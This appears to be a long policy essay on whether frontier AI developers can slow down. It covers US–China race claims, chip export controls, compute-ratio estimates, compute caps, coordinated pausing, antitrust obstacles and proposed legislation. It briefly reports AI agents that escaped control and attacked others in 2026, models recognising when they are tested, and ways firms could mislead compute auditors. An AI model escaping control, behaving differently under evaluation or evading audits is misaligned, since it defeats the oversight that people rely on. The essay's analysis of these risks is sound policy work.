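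This result is fragile. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. The same estimates imply the opposite effect after rounds in which both players chose Unsafe, with players who were behind becoming somewhat less likely to choose Unsafe again.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If a player had chosen Safe and the two were about level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 84%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. That resembles Google's response to ChatGPT, and it suggests that restraint by one developer might encourage restraint in another. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the associations they found may not be causal.

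A laboratory game can show that people with no special taste for risk respond to a competitor in this way, but not how strongly companies would. The players risked only a small payment of their own, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Companies also have boards, regulators and reputations. Every player had a competitor, so the experiment did not test whether people take fewer risks without one.

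### Racing a rival that is not racing

Sometimes a government races against a rival that has decided not to compete. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided in June 1942 against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, because his advisers thought it would take three to four years. The American project continued, and the Soviet Union used secrets stolen from it to build its own bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that the Americans, overestimating their rivals, accepted a small risk that their first test would ignite the atmosphere.

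In the late 1950s, American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The essay *Are you really in a race?* reports that the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and learned in office that the United States was ahead, according to CSET's *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire*. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, while the United States had about 40. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the fear brought intercontinental missiles into use about five years earlier than otherwise.

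Soviet leaders made a similar mistake in the 1970s. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme, but they assumed that the United States was cheating and built the largest such programme in history. A company or country that slows down AI development could likewise fail to get its rivals to slow down if they cannot check that it has.

These cases show that fear of a rival can do harm, but not how often it is mistaken, because both works chose them as examples of mistakes. The essay also notes that rivals can be underestimated. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four years after the war. According to the Bulletin, the American scientists were right to start their project given what they knew in 1942, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been far worse than an unnecessary programme.

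The Chinese threat to America's lead in AI is also easier to check than Soviet missile numbers were. Anyone can download the best open Chinese models and test them, and they really are only months behind. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the Chinese government intends to race to superintelligence.

### Talk of a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea that China is racing for a decisive advantage in AI a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that this idea is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His co-author on a study of the subject sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

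China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The government has not tried to pool the country's compute, as a state project to build AGI would probably have to. The Wire China finds no sign of an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, so American companies still have Chinese competitors even if Beijing is not racing.

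American companies have used the story of a race with China to seek money and to oppose regulation. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

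Officials now make the same argument. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the image of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

But people have used the same story to justify opposite policies. President Biden's officials used it to justify restricting chip sales to China, while some of Trump's advisers argue that America wins if Chinese AI runs on American chips. Rendall and colleagues take the looser chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing. Politicians may therefore often use the story to defend policies they already wanted.

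Americans began talking about an AI race in 2017, but the Chinese government's published plans still show little sign of one, so at that level the talk has not yet created the race it describes. The harm to cooperation is easier to see. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Anthropic shares some responsibility, because Amodei has argued since 2024 that democracies must stay ahead of China.

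### Does a careful leader spread good practice?

Amodei says the "race to the top" means setting an example that competition for staff and customers pushes others to follow, rather than beating careless companies to the finish. But he accepts that being ahead, which makes the example more powerful, "also accelerates the field". His case therefore depends on whether Anthropic spreads careful practices faster than it speeds up AI development.

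The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that a careful lab can influence its rivals. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But Anthropic's example was not the only cause. The British government asked companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies promised to produce them.

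Two later cases also fit the theory. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent in July. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as its employees, and the White House Accord that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Bad practice has spread as well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from promises to pause. On military use, they have also moved towards companies with less strict rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all four once banned military uses of their AI, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships.

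Practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a framework, have spread further and lasted better than promises that could make a company lose its lead. The race to the top has also had less effect on the rivals that matter most to the argument against slowing down. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still have no full safety policy, and xAI's policy has not made its models behave well.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

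On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They object that it is racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control or put too much power in a few hands. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

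More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed the limited pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as "Beff Jezos". People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on whether it should slow down. Igor Babuschkin, another signer, co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has advised xAI.

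Anthropic announced and explained its change of February 2026, so the word "quietly" better fits the exception it put in a footnote in 2024. The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. The AI Safety Index suggests that Anthropic is the most careful of the leading developers, but that doesn't mean it is safe.

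Amodei gave his side of the argument 12 days later, in his second essay on pacing. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes and had not perfectly handled the tension between leading and accelerating, but that its record validated the strategy. He argued that a company like Anthropic can make AI less dangerous overall than if the company did not exist. Nobody can check that, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. The training delay he announced in the same essay answers the charge of racing more directly, because it gives up at least six weeks of the lead that critics accuse Anthropic of chasing.

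## Can limits on chips keep rivals behind?

Amodei wants the American industry to slow down, and he would limit the danger from China by denying it advanced chips. If Chinese companies lacked the compute to overtake, American companies could slow down and keep the lead. Chips are easier to withhold than anything else that goes into AI because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, while anyone can easily copy a method or a model's weights. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

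### How the controls work

Since October 2022, exporters have needed an American licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips. Other rules cover the equipment for making them, and Chinese manufacturers cannot buy ASML's best machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a higher share of chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, are faulty as a result, and the working ones perform worse than TSMC's.

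For years these rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

The US government has also changed its policy several times on which chips China may buy. The table draws on ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

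| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration required licences for the most advanced chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| July 2025 | It allowed H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds |
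| January 2026 | The Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule restricted remote access to chips abroad |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the November rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It also makes it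 harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

The rule treats compute as significant above 12 million points of processing performance. A chip's points are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer Blackwell B200s. DePue estimated that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips to train V4 Pro, so a Chinese company could no longer rent enough chips at one site to train such a model without a licence. It could still rent enough for many smaller experiments. It might also split a larger project among several sites, although the rule counts linked data centres as one.

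Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them, so any effect on Chinese models will appear later.

Enforcement also depends on politics. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, a job the bureau normally does itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". A several-year slowdown would rely on a policy that Washington has revised almost every few months since the spring of 2025.

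### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and concludes that the United States would not lose too much by doing it. Parrack sees the main American advantage as a lead of several years in compute, rather than a lead of a few months in models.

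Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Other estimates range from about six to ten. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang's *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, puts the ratio at about seven, and Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, puts it at ten. Alexander opposes stopping unilaterally, but he and Parrack agree that a large compute lead leaves room for safety measures.

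The advantage of one company over another is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Speed increases less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The numbers fit a square-root rule (√3.5 is about 1.87), which Gan's model also uses. Nobody knows the true relationship precisely. The company would be 1.65 times as fast if speed rose with compute to the power of 0.4, and 2.4 times as fast if the power were 0.7.

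The American company would need only as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart to match its speed, which is 29% of what it has (1 ÷ 3.5). This figure doesn't depend on the square-root rule. The company could use the other 71% for safety, security or customers. Research that would have taken a year at full speed would take about 22 months. If the company instead used twice as much compute as its counterpart, the same research would take about 16 months, and the company would still pull further ahead.

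The United States would also have far more compute left for running AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each country uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three competing American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 15. Parrack expects the surplus to provide several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but Ding's work on how slowly armies adopt new technology gives reason to doubt that more AI workers would quickly increase military power.

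Parrack adds that pacing might not delay a company much anyway, because hurrying causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it had to notify more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done. Still, a company can't know in advance which setbacks a slower pace would prevent.

The argument supports slowing down but not halting completely, because a country that does no capability research makes no progress, however many chips it has. The argument also doesn't apply to a single company such as Anthropic, which has nothing close to a 3.5-fold advantage over OpenAI or Google.

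### What if China pools its chips?

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. The 3.5-fold advantage is between individual companies. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading Chinese company has 20% of China's compute. Its American counterpart then has the equivalent of 70% of China's total. If Beijing put all its chips into one project, that project would have more compute than the American company and do research about 1.2 times as fast. Pooling would erase the American company's advantage if the leading Chinese company had less than 29% of the national total.

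CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that the amount of compute a country concentrates matters more than its national total. It estimates that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly runs several times larger, but that a single frontier model could require millions by 2030 if current trends continue. Pooling chips therefore threatens the American lead more in the next few years than later. It would also take chips away from Chinese businesses and consumers, and Beijing has not yet tried it. If it did, the United States could pool its own chips or speed up again.

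### What if the controls fail?

The advantage would also shrink if China obtained many more chips. The table applies the square-root rule to Parrack's figures and assumes that the leading Chinese company's compute changes in proportion to China's total.

| China's compute | National ratio | American company's advantage | Its research speed compared with its Chinese counterpart's | Share of its compute needed to match |
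|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Parrack's estimate | 18 to 1 | 7 times | 2.6 times | 14% |
| As Parrack estimates | 9 to 1 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 29% |
| Double | 4.5 to 1 | 1.75 times | 1.3 times | 57% |
| Triple | 3 to 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 86% |

Even if China doubled its compute overnight, an American company could keep pace using a little over half of its own. If China tripled its compute, the company would need nearly all of its own to keep pace.

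The 9-to-1 ratio may not include smuggled chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the ratio already includes them, perfect enforcement would move China towards the top row. If it doesn't, China is already close to the row for double the compute.

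### What if America loses the lead by accident?

An American company that tried to match a Chinese rival's pace would have to know that pace, but estimates already differ by months on how far behind Chinese models are. A mistake could be hard to reverse once AI does much of the research. If Chinese researchers had AI that made them twice as fast as Americans with the same chips, then by the square-root rule an American company would need four times as much compute to keep up, and it has only 3.5 times as much. The plan is therefore safer with a margin, such as spending twice what the Chinese company does.

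The margin can be smaller if Chinese companies do little of the work themselves. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that China develops at home from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Parrack's figures imply that a Chinese company's own research runs at about 53% of the leading American company's speed. In Gan's calibration it is only about 13%, so the American company would need far less of its compute to keep its lead. A US slowdown would give Chinese companies less to distil, but it would not reduce chip smuggling.

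### How many restricted chips reach China?

*미가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation into one route by which Nvidia chips may have reached China. The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but not its American affiliate, Aivres, which could still buy from Nvidia. In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of products from Aivres, and sources told the newspaper that many of the chips ended up in China. In late 2024, American inspectors had found chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in 2025.

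Estimates of total smuggling vary widely. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts it at $10 billion, which would buy about 140,000 chips at the $70,000 each that DePue assumed, or perhaps 330,000 older ones at $30,000. The two estimates may count different things, but both describe large-scale smuggling.

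Smuggled chips reportedly sell in China for several times the normal price, which buyers would not pay if the controls had no effect. Chinese companies can get restricted chips, but fewer than they want and at higher prices.

The US government has since blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, but this may leave a loophole for lower-performance chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Nvidia will require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

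### What China makes, and what its developers lack

China's own chips do not yet make up for the shortage. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's raw speed, so that output would equal about 480,000 H100s. That is less than half the number of restricted Nvidia chips already in China, based on an estimate by Nanos and colleagues.

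Chinese developers describe compute as a limit. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng blamed chip bans, not a lack of money, for his company's difficulties, and the company's paper on V3.2 attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to its smaller training budget. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to its next generation while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. Chinese developers may exaggerate the shortage to argue against the controls, but spending figures support their account. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

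A shortage of compute has not left Chinese models far behind. CNAS (2025) argued in July 2025 that the gap in capabilities should widen as the controls took effect. It has not clearly widened, since most lags measured in 2026 are no longer than the seven-month average for 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence against strict controls, which China never faced, but stronger evidence against relying on the controls as the United States has enforced them so far.

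### Do controls strengthen or provoke the rival?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones abroad. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, makes the related objection that controls may give Huawei and Cambricon a large home market without Nvidia, which subsidies could not provide. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls may well have encouraged innovation in China instead of holding it back.

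However, China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022 and made it a goal of the Made in China 2025 plan. Controls on equipment also limit how much Huawei can produce, no matter how many customers it has. Whether the controls backfire depends on timing. If AI becomes dangerous in 2027 or 2028, as AI Futures Project forecast in *Why America Wins*, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will come too late to affect a slowdown now. If progress takes longer, the controls could help create a rival that no longer needs American chips, leaving Washington without its means of holding China back.

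Chip controls can also make the rivalry more hostile. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says they stem partly from the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will win everything. Beijing already sees Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China down, and the November rule appeared as Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* essay, however, argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its compute advantage.

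Chip limits could plausibly make China either more or less willing to reach an agreement. If China cannot catch up, it has more reason to negotiate, and Washington could offer access to chips in return. But China also has less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it permanently behind. Trump decided to allow H200 sales weeks after discussing chips with Xi, so Beijing may reasonably think the controls are negotiable. That makes them more useful in negotiations but less reliable as a way to keep China behind during a long slowdown.

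### Limits on compute at home

Export controls don't limit chip sales to careless companies in the United States. xAI can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. If Anthropic slowed down alone, xAI would gain on it, and only domestic rules could prevent that.

Some laws already use compute to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest to publish a safety framework. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. These thresholds trigger duties but don't limit how much compute anyone uses, and they become outdated as methods improve. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3 performed at least as well with about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold.

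Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before a large training run, and the government could refuse until the company had adequate safeguards. This would put the most pressure on companies with the weakest safeguards, whereas a voluntary slowdown restrains only careful companies. But capability research includes thousands of smaller experiments and a growing amount of work by AI agents, so a company could make a lot of progress without needing a licence.

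Limits on a company's total research compute would cover that work too. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose such limits with little preparation, using outside auditors to check compliance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

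Parrack's figures suggest that a 15% cap is close to the lowest the United States could set without falling behind in research compute. If a Chinese company also used 64% of its compute for capability research, an American company capped at 15% would have 82% as much research compute (3.5 × 15 ÷ 64). A cap of about 18% would keep them level. If the Chinese company used only 30%, because it needed the rest for customers, the American company would have 1.75 times as much at the 15% cap.

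To enforce the cap, each company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. A longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), says the basic method is not robust enough, because a company could use unreported chips or label capability research as safety work. They think that with extra checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% could really be using 21%, which would make its research about 18% faster. Companies that opposed the cap would have the most reason to exploit that margin.

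## Can developers and governments slow down together?

Chip controls are a way to hold rivals back without their consent. The other proposal is to persuade rivals to slow down at the same time. The argument against slowing down alone doesn't apply to a joint slowdown, because the harm it describes comes from rivals that keep going.

### "We stop if others stop"

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down only if named others do the same, so a company can make one without fear of being overtaken. Anthropic came close to making one in its June 2026 post, and Altman and Hassabis have suggested they would stop if others did.

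No joint pause has followed, partly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each wait for the other two to stop, and all three can continue indefinitely without breaking their promises. They could agree on a date to pause, or one of them could pause briefly first. A company that pauses for two weeks, and extends the pause only if others join, risks just two weeks of its lead. Anthropic's training delay might have served this purpose, but Anthropic did not tie its length to what rivals did.

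A conditional promise also fails if nobody can check whether others have met the condition. A company could announce that it had stopped its large training runs but quietly continue with smaller experiments. It would gain most from cheating when everyone else had stopped. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks no company paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. He also quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

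Conditions that reassure a company making a promise can look like escape clauses to everyone else. In its commentary on the June post, Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic had attached strict limitations to its proposal.

### A 2023 scheme for pausing together

The best-developed plan for companies is older than most of the models it would now cover. In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from GovAI, proposed five steps:

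1. Developers or outsiders test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find security flaws or design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
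5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

A pause would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop companies from publishing related research. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

The scheme has a clearer trigger than a general moratorium, because developers stop only when a test finds dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a result would have to be, or which models count as similar. Companies will be stopping constantly if the threshold is too low, and will miss a dangerous model if it is too high. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought a laboratory should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is easy to agree with when "sufficiently" is undefined.

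The events of summer 2026 were close to the case the scheme was designed for. Under the scheme, OpenAI would have told its competitors as soon as it learned what its escaped agents had done, and they would have paused work on similar models. Instead, Hugging Face announced the attack first. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which resembles the third step, but no agreement required them to.

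### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to stop making something may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, such an agreement.

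Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme. Felstead finds that the legal danger varies a good deal among them.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers formally agree to pause | High, because a court could condemn the agreement outright |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
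| The law requires developers to pause | Almost none, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also prove that an illegal agreement existed. A safety defence might not help. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

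Some critics doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to slow down together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) opposes a general exemption but looks for ways to permit joint safety testing and information sharing while keeping the core principles of competition law. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on which kinds of safety cooperation they would tolerate. He thinks a law requiring everyone to stop at a set level of capability would be cleaner, but in June 2025 he saw no sign of one coming.

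Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. But it doesn't excuse a company that could pause on its own, and a government can still slow them all.

### From the July letter to the White House

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked Washington to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed system that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Such a system would address both weaknesses of the conditional promise, since nobody would have to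 go first or rely on a rival's word.

The companies' leaders took a position close to that of their staff. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

Amodei's September essay turned the request into a three-step plan:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
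2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not insist on this order. He describes the first step as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else. Starting there is sensible because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy but doesn't have to slow down, and its rivals gain a way to check later promises.

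The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's own company was winning. If every company slows down equally, their ranking stays the same, which benefits the leader most. That is a reason to let someone other than the leader write the rules, but it doesn't suggest that a joint slowdown would be unsafe.

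On 29 September President Trump gathered the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for companies to have "four layers of controls and auditing", including independent oversight by their boards and checks by outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

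These terms govern how companies check their models but don't limit how fast they develop new ones. Basu summed up the bargain as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Accord did bring xAI and Meta into the same agreement as the more careful companies. If they really admit outside evaluators, a later agreement about speed would be easier to check.

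### Amodei's outline for a law

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. His second essay set out five principles. The table also draws on Parekh's summary of them.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block a release or a training run |
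| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described |
| Speed limit | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security |

Amodei had considered pacing development either by limiting the compute that companies use for capability research or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer rather than simply slowing it down. But officials can measure compute more easily than safety, and thresholds work only if the tests are reliable. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Parekh thinks that combining these thresholds with the power to block training comes close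 to requiring a licence to train, and that this far-reaching idea got the least attention.

Such a law would keep careful American companies from losing ground to careless American competitors, which would have to change the most. Companies could also comply without risking an antitrust suit. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey it. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

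Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage. He and Amodei had already clashed in August, when Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

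Sacks has a point that a common rule would benefit some companies more than others. A company with good safeguards, such as Anthropic, would pass a threshold more easily than xAI, and a rich company can afford more lawyers and testers. But anyone who fears careless developers should want the rules to be hardest on them. A law that covered only the frontier would also spare small companies until they got close to it. The charge of regulatory capture applies better to how officials would set the thresholds than to the idea of a common rule.

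The plan's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay, published the same day as Amodei's, named no role for government, waiting period or means of enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some senators are preparing AI legislation, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

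### What the United States and China have said

The two governments have agreed on far less than the companies have. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his November essay. A hotline could let one government warn the other about escaped agents before they spread, or explain that an attack was an accident. The hotline resembles the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but without the pause that follows.

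China's public statements on AI risk are mixed. Its ministries dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering and a bid for hegemony. But in November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

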